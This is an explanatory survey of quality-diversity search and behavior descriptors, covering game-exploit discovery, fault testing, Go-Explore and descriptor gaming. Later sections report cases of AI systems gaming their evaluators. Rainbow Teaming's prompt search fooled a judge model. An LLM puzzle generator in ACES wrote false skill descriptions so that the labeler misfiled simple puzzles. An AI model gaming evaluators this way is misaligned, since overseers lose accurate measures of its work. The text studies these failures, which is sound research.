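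The baseline was 20 agents trained independently, each from a different random starting point. Nine learned to take a snap shot, a quick shot with little backswing, from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned to take a backhand shot from the right. If both strategies were exploits, developers would have to fix the goalie before independent training was likely to find a third.

Their alternative, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains agents one after another:

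1. Train an agent until it reaches a 90 percent scoring chance or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, then record its most common shot type and the average position of its shots.
3. Add this record to a list of earlier strategies, unless the agent's scoring chance is below 10 percent.
4. Train a new agent that earns nothing for using a strategy similar to one on the list.

The shot type and position are the descriptor. Write t for the type and p for the position. A strategy z = (t, p) is similar to an earlier strategy z′ = (t′, p′) if

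t = t′ and the distance between p and p′ is at most 2 meters

The reward for agent number i is then

rᵢ(z) = r(z) if z is not similar to any strategy on the list, and 0 otherwise

where r(z) is the ordinary reward. A backhand shot taken 1 meter from an earlier backhand earns nothing, while a snapshot from exactly the same place earns the full reward. The researchers chose this rule after feedback from the game's developers.

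RAID uses reinforcement learning, not an evolutionary algorithm. Its list works partly like an archive, although RAID has no cells and does not breed new agents from old ones. Unlike a novelty score, RAID's reward is all or nothing. An earlier strategy keeps its place on the list even if a similar one would score more often, whereas MAP-Elites would give the cell to the better scorer.

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice, once with 30 agents, which took 48 hours, and once with 10, which took 14 hours. When they compared the first ten agents of each run with the baseline, RAID found both of the baseline's strategies and eight more. Later agents in the longer run did less well, with eleven of the last 20 staying below the 10 percent threshold. The researchers stopped the search after only three of the last eleven agents had produced a valid strategy.

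When the researchers first showed RAID's results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Those exploits were still present because the agents played an out-of-date version of the game. This is good evidence that the method can reach exploits that matter to testers, because people had found the same exploits independently. But the researchers do not say how many of the testers' exploits RAID missed or whether the two baseline strategies were among the six, and they do not report a confirmed exploit that the testers had overlooked. They do not disclose which strategies were the exploits, to avoid helping players cheat.

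The descriptor recorded only the end of each attack, but it also affected the earlier part. Two agents in the longer run shot from almost the same place, one with a backhand and the other with a snapshot, and they approached from opposite sides to make these shots work. A short descriptor can therefore bring out differences it does not measure, if a candidate needs them to get a new descriptor value and still score.

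People still had to decide which strategies were exploits. A reliable way to score may exploit a flaw in the goalie or use a skill that the designers wanted to reward, and RAID cannot distinguish between the two. Testers can put known strategies on the list before the search starts, including ways of scoring that the designers intended. This saves time but could hide an exploit that uses the same type of shot within 2 meters of an intended strategy, because later agents would get no reward for finding it.

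### What the shot descriptor missed

Some agents surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The descriptor in the first version of their program depended on a shot, so the program did not record these goals properly, and later agents could presumably still earn a reward for the same trick. When there is no shot, the final descriptor uses the puck's last position before the goal. The researchers see the episode as further evidence that it is hard to define an exploit before seeing one.

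Averaging caused another failure. The eighth agent in the shorter run took wrist shots from two areas, depending on where it started. RAID averaged the positions of the agent's 100 shots and drew the 2-meter circle around that average, but about a third of the shots lay outside the circle. Later agents could therefore earn a reward for repeating part of a strategy already on the list.

Fuchs and colleagues describe a worse, hypothetical case in which an agent shoots from two positions more than 4 meters apart, half of the time from each. If the positions were 6 meters apart, the average would be 3 meters from both. The circle would then exclude an area from which the agent never shot, and the next agent could copy the whole strategy for full reward. They had also seen agents that switched between shot types, although the list stores only the most common type. They suggest grouping an agent's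 shots into clusters instead of averaging them.

RAID also cannot show that developers have fixed an exploit. The two runs found many of the same strategies, but the eighth strategy in each did not appear in the other. An exploit might therefore be missing from a new run because the search found other strategies instead, not because the goalie improved. Testing the old agents against the new goalie would not help much either. These agents depend so closely on the original goalie's behavior that a small change can make them fail even if the weakness is still there. A human tester has to imitate the strategy to check whether it still works.

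### Different failures of one controller

Electronic Arts varied the attacker to find weaknesses in a goalie. Testers can also leave a trained controller unchanged and vary the situations it faces. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests should look for different kinds of failure rather than as many failures as possible, because many similar car crashes reveal little about a driving program.

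In their method, each candidate is a starting situation. The descriptor measures what the controller does in that situation, and the search looks for situations in which the controller collects little reward. A separate rule decides whether the controller has failed. This makes failures easier to recognize than in the hockey game, because the researchers could define a crash or an illegal move beforehand. They used three standard test problems:

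| Problem | What the search varies | Descriptor | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The initial force on a spacecraft | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | Crashing or leaving the visible area |
| Bipedal Walker | The obstacles in a two-legged robot's path | Average position relative to the goal and average body angle | The body hitting the ground |
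| Taxi | The positions of the taxi and passenger, and the destination | Number of actions before pickup and from pickup to drop-off | An illegal action or a collision |

They compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an existing tool that modifies earlier test situations and favors those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of events. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. The next table gives the number of distinct failure-causing situations that each method found, relative to random testing:

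| Problem | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three problems. In this comparison, two slightly different situations that lead to the same crash count as two faults, so Mazouni and colleagues measured the variety of failures separately. They divided descriptor space into a 50 × 50 grid and counted the cells that contained at least one failure. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189 percent more cells than random testing, and novelty search filled 138 percent more. In the other two problems, no method differed significantly from random testing on this measure. On Bipedal Walker, one of those two, MAP-Elites therefore found more failures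 but not significantly more kinds of failure, as defined by its own descriptor.

The researchers also measured variety without the descriptor, by comparing how far apart the failed trials were when they ended. In Lunar Lander, the failures from MAP-Elites and novelty search were up to 30 percent closer together by this measure than those from random testing. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft first touched down at many places and speeds but later hit the same edge of the landscape. The descriptor recorded only the first contact, so these failures would have different descriptors even though they ended in the same way.

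Whether these count as many faults or one depends on what the tester needs to know. A tester studying how the controller approaches the ground would want to see the different landings, but one looking for dangerous places in the landscape would learn little from repeated collisions with the same edge. Mazouni and colleagues conclude that final states alone are not enough to find diverse faults. Their result also shows that relying on the descriptor alone is risky, since the grid count would have suggested much more variety than the final states did.

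The choice of descriptor affected novelty search more than MAP-Elites. The researchers tested four pairs of features on Bipedal Walker, taken from a list that included distance, body angle, jumping and the forces at the robot's joints. MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing with every pair, although its advantage fell from 30 percent to as little as 11.5 percent. Depending on the pair, novelty search found anywhere from about 20 percent fewer failures than random testing to 90 percent more. The researchers attribute this difference to MAP-Elites also using the controller's reward to guide its search, while novelty search uses only the descriptor. All four pairs used features that people had chosen as meaningful, so the experiment does not show how well MAP-Elites would work with a descriptor unrelated to the way the robot fails.

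## How the descriptor steers where the search goes

In the Bipedal Walker tests, swapping one pair of descriptor features for another took novelty search from worse than random testing to much better. The choice has such a large effect because the descriptor helps determine which candidates survive to become parents of later ones.

### Alignment

A descriptor's alignment is the degree to which moving through descriptor space also moves the search toward success at the task. According to *Quality Diversity*, a designer can expect high alignment if candidates with the same descriptor have similar fitness and neighboring parts of descriptor space have similar best fitness. A maze robot's final position meets both conditions, because each position has exactly one fitness value and nearby positions usually have similar values.

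The number of legs on a simulated creature is an unaligned descriptor. Six-legged creatures may walk well or badly, and producing the first seven-legged one does not bring the search closer to good walking. Designers often choose unaligned descriptors anyway because they want to see different bodies. *Quality Diversity* notes that most quality-diversity applications published by 2016 used them.

Huber, Helenon and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward*, give a formal definition. Write f_s for the score above which a candidate counts as successful. The goal space G is the set of descriptors that successful candidates can have:

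G = { b(x) : f(x) > f_s }

Let pₙ be the probability that the search has found a successful candidate, with a descriptor in G, after n evaluations. The descriptor is aligned with the task if

pₙ → 1 as n → ∞

The candidate itself has to succeed, because a descriptor value in G doesn't guarantee success. If the descriptor is final orientation, the robot that turns on the spot could have a value in G without having gone anywhere.

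The definition also needs an assumption about how the search behaves. Huber and colleagues adopt Doncieux and colleagues' hypothesis that novelty search eventually spreads evenly over all the descriptor values it can reach. Without such an assumption, the condition would be a weak test of the descriptor. A program that generated candidates at random, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would satisfy it with any descriptor, because the chance of at least one success in n candidates, 1 − 0.999999ⁿ, approaches 1 as n grows.

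Huber and colleagues also note that the goal has to be reachable with the given controller and environment, and that the hypothesis concerns pure novelty search, not quality-diversity search, in which fitness also influences what survives. The definition also sets no limit on the number of evaluations, so a descriptor that led to success only after a trillion of them would still count as aligned. Treating alignment as a matter of degree is more useful for choosing between two descriptors.

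### Two descriptors in three mazes

In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) showed that descriptor alignment affects how well quality-diversity algorithms perform. Their test maze was fairly easy, and unaligned descriptors often slowed the search without preventing it from finding solutions. The researchers added two much harder mazes in *Quality Diversity* to find out whether the algorithms would eventually fail.

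The endpoint descriptor records the robot's final position and is strongly aligned with reaching the goal. The direction descriptor has 1,024 cells, one for each sequence of compass directions. Robots filled its cells from inside a dead end, which shows that it is not strongly aligned with reaching the goal.

The harder mazes, called gauntlets, each have four routes to the goal. Every route is a chain of smaller mazes about as difficult as Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. Because of time limits, a robot that wanders into a dead end can't still finish. In the asymmetric gauntlet some routes are easier than others, while in the symmetric gauntlet all four are about equally hard. The researchers tested 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor, running each 20 times in every maze. A run lasted 250,000 evaluations in the small maze and a million in the gauntlets.

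They assumed that the user wanted robots that reach the goal while facing many different sequences of directions. They therefore always computed the QD-score with the direction descriptor, even when the search itself had used the endpoint. The next table compares quality-diversity searches that used only one of the two descriptors:

| Maze | Reaching the goal | QD-score, measured by direction |
|---|---|---|
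| Small | Both succeed in every run | Higher with the direction descriptor |
| Asymmetric gauntlet | Better with the endpoint descriptor | About the same |
| Symmetric gauntlet | Better with the endpoint descriptor | Higher with the endpoint descriptor |

In both gauntlets, every search that used only the direction descriptor did significantly worse at reaching the goal than a search that followed fitness alone. In the symmetric gauntlet, only one of these methods found any solutions. It was a version of MAP-Elites that stores two candidates per cell, and it found two solutions in 20 runs. Every search that used the endpoint descriptor, alone or with the direction descriptor, did significantly better than fitness alone.

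The QD-score result is more surprising. In the hardest maze, a search that used the endpoint was better at collecting good robots that face in different directions than a search for different directions was. The endpoint search got further into the maze, and the robots it found there happened to face in many directions.

The direction descriptor fails because an archive compares only candidates that fall in the same cell. Suppose one robot ends in a dead end close to the goal, and another has left the dead end and started along the real route. If both faced the same sequence of directions, they compete for one cell. The algorithm scores them by straight-line distance to the goal, so the robot in the dead end wins, and the search loses the parent it needed. With the endpoint descriptor, the two robots would be in different cells and both would survive. *Quality Diversity* concludes that searching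 for unaligned diversity does not protect against a deceptive fitness function, because the part of the algorithm that selects for quality can be deceived too.

### Searching with several descriptors

The user in this example still wants variety in direction, so replacing the direction descriptor with the endpoint does not fully solve the problem. *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) proposed using several descriptors in the same search. One way is to run MAP-Elites with two grids, one for endpoint and one for direction. The program takes equal numbers of parents from each grid and compares each newcomer with the occupant of its cell in both. The newcomer may enter one grid, both or neither.

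Another version builds on novelty search with local competition, an early quality-diversity algorithm. It gives each candidate three scores:

1. The novelty of its endpoint.
2. The novelty of its sequence of directions.
3. The share of its 20 nearest neighbors, measured by direction, that have lower fitness.

The algorithm ranks a candidate highest if every rival that beats it on one of these scores does worse on another, instead of adding the scores together. A robot in an unexplored corridor can therefore survive even if it is far from the goal and faces in ordinary directions.

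In the *Quality Diversity* experiments, the search that combined both descriptors was among the best in all three mazes by QD-score. It had a clear lead in the asymmetric gauntlet, and in the symmetric gauntlet it did not differ significantly from the best method that used the endpoint alone. There, searches using only direction improved quickly but stalled at a low QD-score, while those using only the endpoint improved slowly but ended much higher. The combined search improved quickly and also reached a high score.

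On the symmetric gauntlet, searches with both descriptors did far better than searches with direction alone, but they were significantly worse at reaching the goal than the two best methods that used only the endpoint. They spent some of their effort on robots that faced in new directions without getting further. These results support a weaker claim than the one in the 2016 conference paper, which presents the approach as a way to pursue any kind of diversity without giving up the ability to solve hard problems.

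Joining the two descriptors into one would be simpler, but it would make the grid too large. If the endpoint grid had 1,000 cells, two separate grids would have 2,024 cells in total, while a joint grid would have 1,000 × 1,024, or more than a million. Novelty search has no grid, so it could use the joint descriptor, but it would have a far larger space to explore.

Separate grids could also preserve more exploits, because an exploit would need to be distinctive in only one of them, though the researchers did not test this. For example, a robot that climbed over a wall to reach an ordinary spot might lose its place in the endpoint grid to a fitter robot that drove there. It could still keep a cell in the direction grid if its route had made it face in an unusual sequence of directions.

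According to Huber and colleagues, a descriptor has two jobs. It drives the search by helping it discover solutions, and it describes the results by distinguishing the solutions from one another. In the gauntlets, the endpoint is better for driving the search, while direction describes the variety that the user wants.

In some tasks it is hard to find any descriptor that drives the search reliably. Huber and colleagues wanted a robot arm to grasp objects in many different ways. A grasp counted as successful if the hand was touching the object and the object was above its starting height for ten steps in a row. A descriptor that recorded everything relevant to this condition would need 12 numbers for the position and orientation of both hand and object at each of the ten steps, or 120 in total. Quality-diversity algorithms usually work with descriptors of fewer than ten numbers.

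The researchers settled for the position of the hand when it first touched the object, which takes three numbers. This descriptor is unaligned, since an arm could touch every point on a mug without lifting it. It is also undefined when the arm misses the object, as it does in many random movements, so the program recorded three zeros in those cases. The researchers compared 15 methods on two robot hands and five objects. Versions of MAP-Elites that favored candidates that had already grasped the object when selecting parents performed best by a large margin, while methods driven by novelty explored poorly. An unaligned descriptor can therefore work if something else, such as the choice of parents, directs the search toward success.

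### Which candidates to treat as the same

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) looked for a more exact explanation of why some descriptors help. They argue that giving two candidates the same descriptor does little harm if their descendants are likely to be equally fit, because exploring from both would be redundant. If one candidate has much more promising descendants, the search may overlook that candidate.

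They define these prospects for a simplified case in which candidates change only by mutation. Let Pr(z → y) be the probability that a mutation turns candidate z into candidate y. The probability D_K(x, y) that x has the descendant y after K generations is then

D₀(x, y) = 1 if x = y, and 0 otherwise

D_K(x, y) = Σ D_{K−1}(x, z) · Pr(z → y), summed over all candidates z

Adding up D_K(x, y) for every y with fitness f gives the probability that x has a descendant of fitness f after K generations. Kistemaker and Whiteson call this the descendant fitness probability. Two candidates have the same prospects if this probability is the same for both at every f and every K.

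One test of the idea used a 100 × 100 grid. Each candidate was a point on the grid, its descriptor was its position, and a mutation moved it by up to three squares in each dimension. The search started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, which took novelty search 63,440 evaluations on average.

The researchers then folded the grid along the diagonal from the start to the goal, so that each point had the same descriptor as its mirror image. Mirror images are equally well placed to reach the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding the grid along the other diagonal gave the goal the same descriptor as the starting point, and only 6 of 70 runs found the goal within two million evaluations. Both folds leave the same number of different descriptors, so the difference in results must come from which points they merge.

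Kistemaker and Whiteson also merged neighboring squares into larger blocks. This never made the search faster, because novelty search already treated neighboring squares as similar, and it made the search slower once the blocks were larger than the mutations. When mutations moved a point by up to 3 squares, the slowdown appeared between block widths of 2 and 5. For mutations of up to 12 squares, it appeared between widths of 10 and 20. Every point in a block has the same descriptor, so the search wanders at random inside it and seldom leaves if the mutations are small. Large blocks can therefore stop a search from reaching the behaviors next to them.

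Results from simulated mazes were less clear. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a descriptor that recorded only the robot's final position with one that recorded its position at eight times. The final position worked better in Lehman and Stanley's easier maze, and the two descriptors did not differ significantly in the hard maze. The final position did much worse in a new star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors. Many robots got stuck in the corridors, so different controllers ended in nearly the same place, and they suggest that a robot's whole path may have been a better guide to its descendants. The final position is just as closely tied to the goal in the star maze as in the others, so alignment with the goal is not enough to identify the best descriptor.

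Designers cannot use descendant fitness probability to choose a descriptor for a real problem. Calculating it requires knowing the fitness of every possible candidate, and anyone who knew that would already have the solution. Kistemaker and Whiteson find it ironic that novelty search, which is meant to work without fitness, depends on prior knowledge that is closely related to fitness.

Under their criterion, how an exploit should be treated depends on whether it affects scores. A scoring loophole usually has descendants that also score well, so a designer who followed the criterion would want to separate it from ordinary strategies. If a simulator bug changes how a robot moves but not how well it or its descendants score, the designer would want to merge it with ordinary movement. In practice, the designer does not know about either exploit when choosing the descriptor.

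### What an aligned descriptor may leave out

An aligned descriptor improves the chance of solving a hard problem, but it may also confine exploration to the designer's idea of success. The search doesn't reward differences that the designer thought irrelevant to the goal, such as the route a wall-climbing robot takes.

There is some evidence of this loss of variety in the small maze, where every method could reach the goal. Searches that used the endpoint alone collected fewer good robots with different sequences of directions than quality-diversity searches that used direction. In the symmetric gauntlet, however, using the endpoint led to more variety in direction, because the other searches made little progress. Alignment may therefore reduce variety when success is easy and increase it when success is hard.

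This evidence concerns kinds of variety that the researchers chose in advance. None of the maze studies counted exploits, so the claim that aligned descriptors miss more of them is an inference. Aligned descriptors can also miss fewer exploits if those exploits lie far along the path to success. For example, a search that never gets past the first room of a game can't find a bug in the last room, no matter what its descriptor could have distinguished there.

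### Go-Explore and the treasure room

In 2019 a search did reach a bug of this kind, in Montezuma's Revenge. In this Atari game, the player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding hazards. Rewards are so far apart that most learning programs of the time made little progress. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, approached the game with an algorithm based on MAP-Elites. Instead of controllers, its archive stores moments in the game, sorted into cells, together with the sequence of actions that led to each one. The algorithm repeats four steps:

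1. Choose a stored cell, with a preference for cells that seem promising, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return to that moment by restoring the saved state of the game.
3. Press buttons at random for a short time.
4. Store every new cell. If the cell is already in the archive, replace its record only if the new route has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

The descriptor of a moment determines which cell it belongs to, and therefore whether the algorithm can start from it later. Ecoffet and colleagues tried two descriptors. The simpler one was the screen image, converted to grayscale, shrunk to 11 × 8 pixels, and reduced to a few levels of brightness. Two moments shared a cell if their reduced images were identical. The more detailed descriptor used knowledge of the game to record the player's position to within a 16 × 16 pixel square, the room, the level, and the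 room where the player had found each key they still held.

With the shrunken images, 57 of 100 runs solved the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug that players call the treasure room curse. The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player to the next level after a while. A particular sequence of actions prevents this, so the player can stay indefinitely and collect gems worth 1,000 points each as they keep appearing.

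The rule for replacing records probably made the algorithm return to the treasure room more often. Each new gem raises the current route's score, so the algorithm may replace the record of a cell in that room many times. Each replacement also resets the count of how often the algorithm has chosen that cell, so that it will explore from there again. The reset is meant to give a better route to a cell a fresh chance, but during the bug a route's score can keep rising without the route reaching anywhere new.

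Runs with the detailed descriptor spent less time on the bug. They solved at least seven levels each and nine on average, and their highest scores came from routes through many levels. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the reduced time on the bug to a rule for choosing cells rather than to the descriptor. In these runs, the rule favored cells in the highest level reached so far, so once a run had reached level 2, the rule drew it away from the treasure room in level 1.

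The rule depends on the level number, which is in the detailed descriptor but not in the shrunken image. The detailed descriptor therefore made the rule possible, but the comparison changes the descriptor and the rule together, so it can't isolate the descriptor's effect. A cleaner test would use the detailed cells with and without the rule. Without the rule, a route that had collected more gems would still replace a lower-scoring route to the same cell, so the detailed descriptor might not have protected the search by itself.

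Favoring high levels suited Ecoffet and colleagues because they wanted to play the game well. They also note that finding such bugs is commercially useful, since developers can fix them before a game is released. A tester with that purpose, like the ones who worked on NHL 26, might prefer to leave this rule out, because it uses the designer's idea of success to choose where to explore and so leaves less time for exploring the exploit.

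### Rooms that look alike

The same two kinds of descriptor had a much larger effect in Pitfall, a game with 255 rooms and only 32 rewards. The next table compares the results of the exploration phase:

| Descriptor | Rooms visited | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken screen image | About 22 | No rewards found |
| Position and room number | 255 | 70,264 on average |

Ecoffet and colleagues believe that the shrunken images failed because many places in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions. This conflation limits exploration because of the replacement rule. Suppose that the player enters a distant room that looks just like one near the start. The cell already has a record, and the new route is longer and has no higher score, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm will never start from the distant room, so it can reach whatever lies beyond only if a single burst of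 random actions gets there.

Doubling the number of brightness levels in the image helped only a little. The search reached up to 30 rooms and then ran out of memory. The extra cells separated images that differed slightly in shade, but not two rooms that look the same. The room number does distinguish them, because the program works it out by following every change of screen since the start of the game. The image lacks this history, and the researchers suggest that a descriptor could include earlier moments as well as the current one.

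Even with the detailed descriptor, the search did not reach some parts of the game. The maximum score in Pitfall is 112,000 points, and the search stopped improving well below that. It had filled all the cells it could reach and could no longer find better routes by starting from the ones it had stored.

### A new bug in the same game

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, explored both games without cells or a hand-made descriptor. Their method, Go-With-Uncertainty, runs many copies of the game in parallel with more or less random button presses. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the surviving copy that has the highest score. Ties go to the copy whose screen is least familiar to a neural network that learns from the screens visited so far. This measure of unfamiliarity does much of what a descriptor would otherwise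 do. When the program chose among surviving copies at random instead, the search failed to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

During this work they discovered a bug in the game that nobody had documented. It occurs in a room in the middle of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the player jumps left from a rope and touches the platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the player receives a reward. Another key appears in the first room after some time, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely.

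Such a loop is especially dangerous for a method that ranks its copies by score. The program runs the copies in several groups, and at the start of each round it moves any group with a lower score to the position of the overall winner. One copy that kept collecting points from the bug could therefore draw all the others to its position. An archive sorted by a descriptor would at least record the other places the search had reached.

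To detect the bug, Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a check that runs whenever the player receives a reward. It first compares a small square of the screen with saved pictures of the middle room. If they match, it measures how much the image around the rope has changed over the last four frames, and a large change indicates a jump. If the check detects both the room and a jump, the program treats the copy as if it had lost a life and replaces it.

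They could write this detector only once they knew about the bug, because it needs pictures of the right room, the location of the rope and the appearance of the jump. In effect it is a descriptor with two values, "this bug" and "anything else", so a different bug in another room would count as "anything else". Players had likewise already described the treasure room bug, so Ecoffet and colleagues could remove the treasure room routes before training a neural network on the best of the rest.

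Go-Explore's detailed descriptor would probably not have made the new bug easy to notice. It records the keys the player holds, but a player who has just lost a key because of the bug has the same descriptor as one who reached the middle room without a key. Only the score would differ, and the algorithm would keep the higher-scoring route as an improvement.

Mhammedi and Cohan also had to decide what counted as a bug. Some of their highest-scoring programs moved back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key to reappear instead of traveling to distant rooms for other keys. The researchers allowed this, although it relies on the same reappearing key as the loop they blocked. They consider the reappearance a feature of the game, since some levels require the player to use the first room's key several times.

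## How a search can fake difference

A search can fill more cells of an archive, or reach a higher average novelty, without finding more of the variety its designer wanted. The maze robot that turns on the spot is an example. Random variation and selection can produce this "gaming" of the descriptor without any program intending to cheat.

### Measured difference and wanted difference

Gaming shows up in a comparison between two collections of candidates, such as an archive early and late in a run, or the archives of two algorithms. Write D(C) for the measured difference in a collection C, for example the number of cells it fills, and W(C) for the difference that the designer wanted. Between collections C₁ and C₂, the search has gamed the descriptor if

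D(C₂) > D(C₁) and W(C₂) ≤ W(C₁)

Suppose an archive of programming exercises fills 20 cells, and a teacher who reads them all finds 20 kinds of exercise. Later the archive fills 60 cells, but the teacher finds only 15 kinds. This is gaming, because measured difference has tripled while wanted difference has fallen. If the teacher had found 30 kinds instead, the search would have made progress, though less than the cell count suggests.

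Applying the definition requires an estimate of W that does not come from the descriptor, such as the teacher's reading, because without one nobody can distinguish gaming from success.

A high score earned by an exploit is one of three other situations that can look similar. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behavior, includes the case of Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Its fitness function was the probability, as estimated by a second model, that an answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that made the second model misjudge safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The fault was in the fitness score, and each prompt could still have been in the right cell.

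A descriptor value can also be unexpected but true, as it was for the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Its gait really was different from the others.

Random error in the descriptor is harder to separate from gaming. If a program gives one exercise in ten a random wrong label, a search that evaluates 1,000 nearly identical exercises will put about 100 of them in the wrong cells. The archive keeps anything that reaches an empty cell, so coverage could rise a lot by luck alone. A fair comparison therefore uses the same labeling program and the same number of evaluations for both collections, so that luck helps both about equally. Labeling an exercise several times also helps, because a random error will usually change or disappear, while an error caused by something in the exercise will tend to come back.

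That second kind of error can turn into gaming because offspring can inherit the misleading feature that causes it. If the feature moves an exercise into a rare cell, the search may breed from that exercise and spread the feature.

### Pictures that nobody could recognize

An early example is *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), which used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for an image classifier. The classifier was a neural network that estimated how likely a picture was to show each of 1,000 kinds of thing. The archive had one cell for each kind, and each cell kept the picture with the highest estimate for its kind. Many cells ended up with pictures that people could not recognize, although the classifier's estimates were close to certainty.

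The classifier supplied both the categories and the scores, so a mistake by the classifier affected both. Someone who counted the categories with a confident match would have concluded that the archive held pictures of hundreds of different objects. The pictures did vary, and some had a feature of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The search gamed the descriptor if the designer wanted a collection of recognizable objects, but a designer who wanted unusual patterns could be satisfied.

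### Programming puzzles sorted by skill

Language models can sort candidates by meaning, but they can make the same kind of mistake. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles in Python. "Autotelic" means that the system sets its own goals.

A puzzle is a short program that tests a proposed answer, and a solution is a second program that produces an answer the test accepts. In one puzzle, the answer must be a string that contains the letter "o" 1,000 times but never twice in a row. One solution repeats "ho" 1,000 times.

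In ACES, the descriptor is the combination of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation, that a puzzle requires. A language model labels each puzzle by choosing these skills from a fixed list. The first version had ten skills, which allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A later version has 20 skills and 21,700 cells, the number of ways to choose zero to five skills from 20.

Fitness in the later version is difficulty. Another language model, the solver, attempts each puzzle 50 times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, then

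fitness = 100 × (1 − s) if s > 0

and the system discards the puzzle if s = 0, because it may have no solution. A puzzle that the solver gets right once in 50 attempts scores 98.

The later version repeats these steps:

1. Choose a target cell at random from all the cells, including empty ones.
2. Find the three nearest cells that contain puzzles, and take one puzzle from each, with a strong preference for difficult ones.
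3. Show these examples to a language model, the generator, and ask it for five new puzzles that require the target skills.
4. Test each puzzle with the solver and discard those it never solves.
5. Have the labeler decide which skills each remaining puzzle requires, and add the puzzle to that cell.

A cell in ACES can hold many puzzles, unlike a cell in standard MAP-Elites. ACES can also target a particular cell by asking a language model for, for example, a puzzle about recursion and strings. ACES still relies on the labeler to check whether the resulting puzzle meets the request.

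### False skill labels

Pourcel and colleagues report that this check failed in preliminary experiments because of what they call label hacking. The generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, even when solving the puzzles did not require those skills. The labeler then assigned the puzzles to rare combinations of skills.

Dharna and colleagues add that the problem appeared in a test that started the archive with only three puzzles. The generator put a detailed but false comment before its code. For example, it described a simple script unrelated to trees as a puzzle that needed tree traversal. The labeler repeated the skills listed in the comment, and most cells filled. The original paper does not mention the three-puzzle start, and neither account gives the number of filled cells.

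Both accounts report high measured difference and simple puzzles. But neither compares the real variety of two collections, so the evidence for gaming is descriptive. Hand-labeled samples from earlier and later in the run would have made it stronger.

The same system could also have had a purely fitness-based exploit. Pourcel and colleagues did not observe one, but they point out that a puzzle's test could ignore the answer and accept it at random one time in 50. In 50 attempts, the solver would then succeed once on average, for a score of 98. The system would discard the 36 percent of such puzzles (0.98⁵⁰) on which the solver never succeeded and keep the other 64 percent. This exploit would make easy or meaningless puzzles look hard even if their skill labels were right, whereas the comments made similar puzzles look different.

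### How false labels spread without training

ACES does not train the generator, so the false claims could not have come from a reward that gradually changed the model's weights. Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying and as learning to hallucinate diversity, but the way ACES works suggests a simpler explanation that requires no intention to deceive.

The prompt names the target skills and asks for puzzles that require them. A language model can easily mention those skills in a comment, even when it fails to write code that uses them. It needs only one such puzzle to start the process, because the archive supplies the rest:

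1. The labeler takes the claim from the comment and puts the puzzle in a rare cell.
2. ACES later selects the puzzle as an example for a nearby target.
3. The generator sees a simple puzzle presented as a correct example of rare skills, and writes more puzzles like it.

The prompt in the system's first version makes the third step especially likely because it prints each example's list of skills above the puzzle, which makes the false label part of the instructions.

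Choosing cells at random also favors mislabeled puzzles. Suppose one cell contains 50 puzzles of equal difficulty, another contains a single mislabeled puzzle, and ACES takes an example from each cell equally often. The mislabeled puzzle will be used as an example 50 times as often as each of the others. Pourcel and colleagues confirm that ACES used such puzzles as examples too often, and that this spread the misleading descriptions.

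The preference for difficult puzzles offers little protection against false labels. A false label often puts a puzzle in an empty cell, where it has no competition and becomes the example however easy it is. The preference helps more in a cell with many puzzles, where the later version's rule makes the hardest one about 148 times as likely to be chosen as the easiest. A simple puzzle with a false label would rarely be chosen there.

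Starting with only three puzzles probably made this worse. If they were in three different cells, ACES would at first have used the same three examples for every target, even unrelated ones. The generator would have had no real example of most skills. The later version's archive starts with 155 puzzles, so a few mislabeled ones would make up a much smaller share of the examples.

### Changing what the labeler sees

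The two accounts also differ about the repair. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers showed the labeler only the code, without the generator's comments. According to Pourcel and colleagues, a language model writes a new description of the finished puzzle without being told which skills the generator was targeting. The labeler then receives the puzzle, a solution and this description.

Both repairs base the label on the puzzle instead of the request. In the original paper's version, the new description could still repeat a misleading comment that the generator left in the code. Pourcel and colleagues say only that their method mitigates the problem, and they warn that any search that optimizes feedback from an AI model is open to similar hacking.

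The labeler can make mistakes even when a puzzle contains no misleading claims. One published puzzle from the version with ten skills requires a palindrome (a word that reads the same in both directions) and a number divisible by 3 and 5. The stored solution gives "deed" and 30. The labeler assigned the puzzle three skills: sorting and searching, counting and combinatorics, and string manipulation. The code neither sorts nor counts. The puzzle's comment does not claim these skills, so this looks like an ordinary labeling error.

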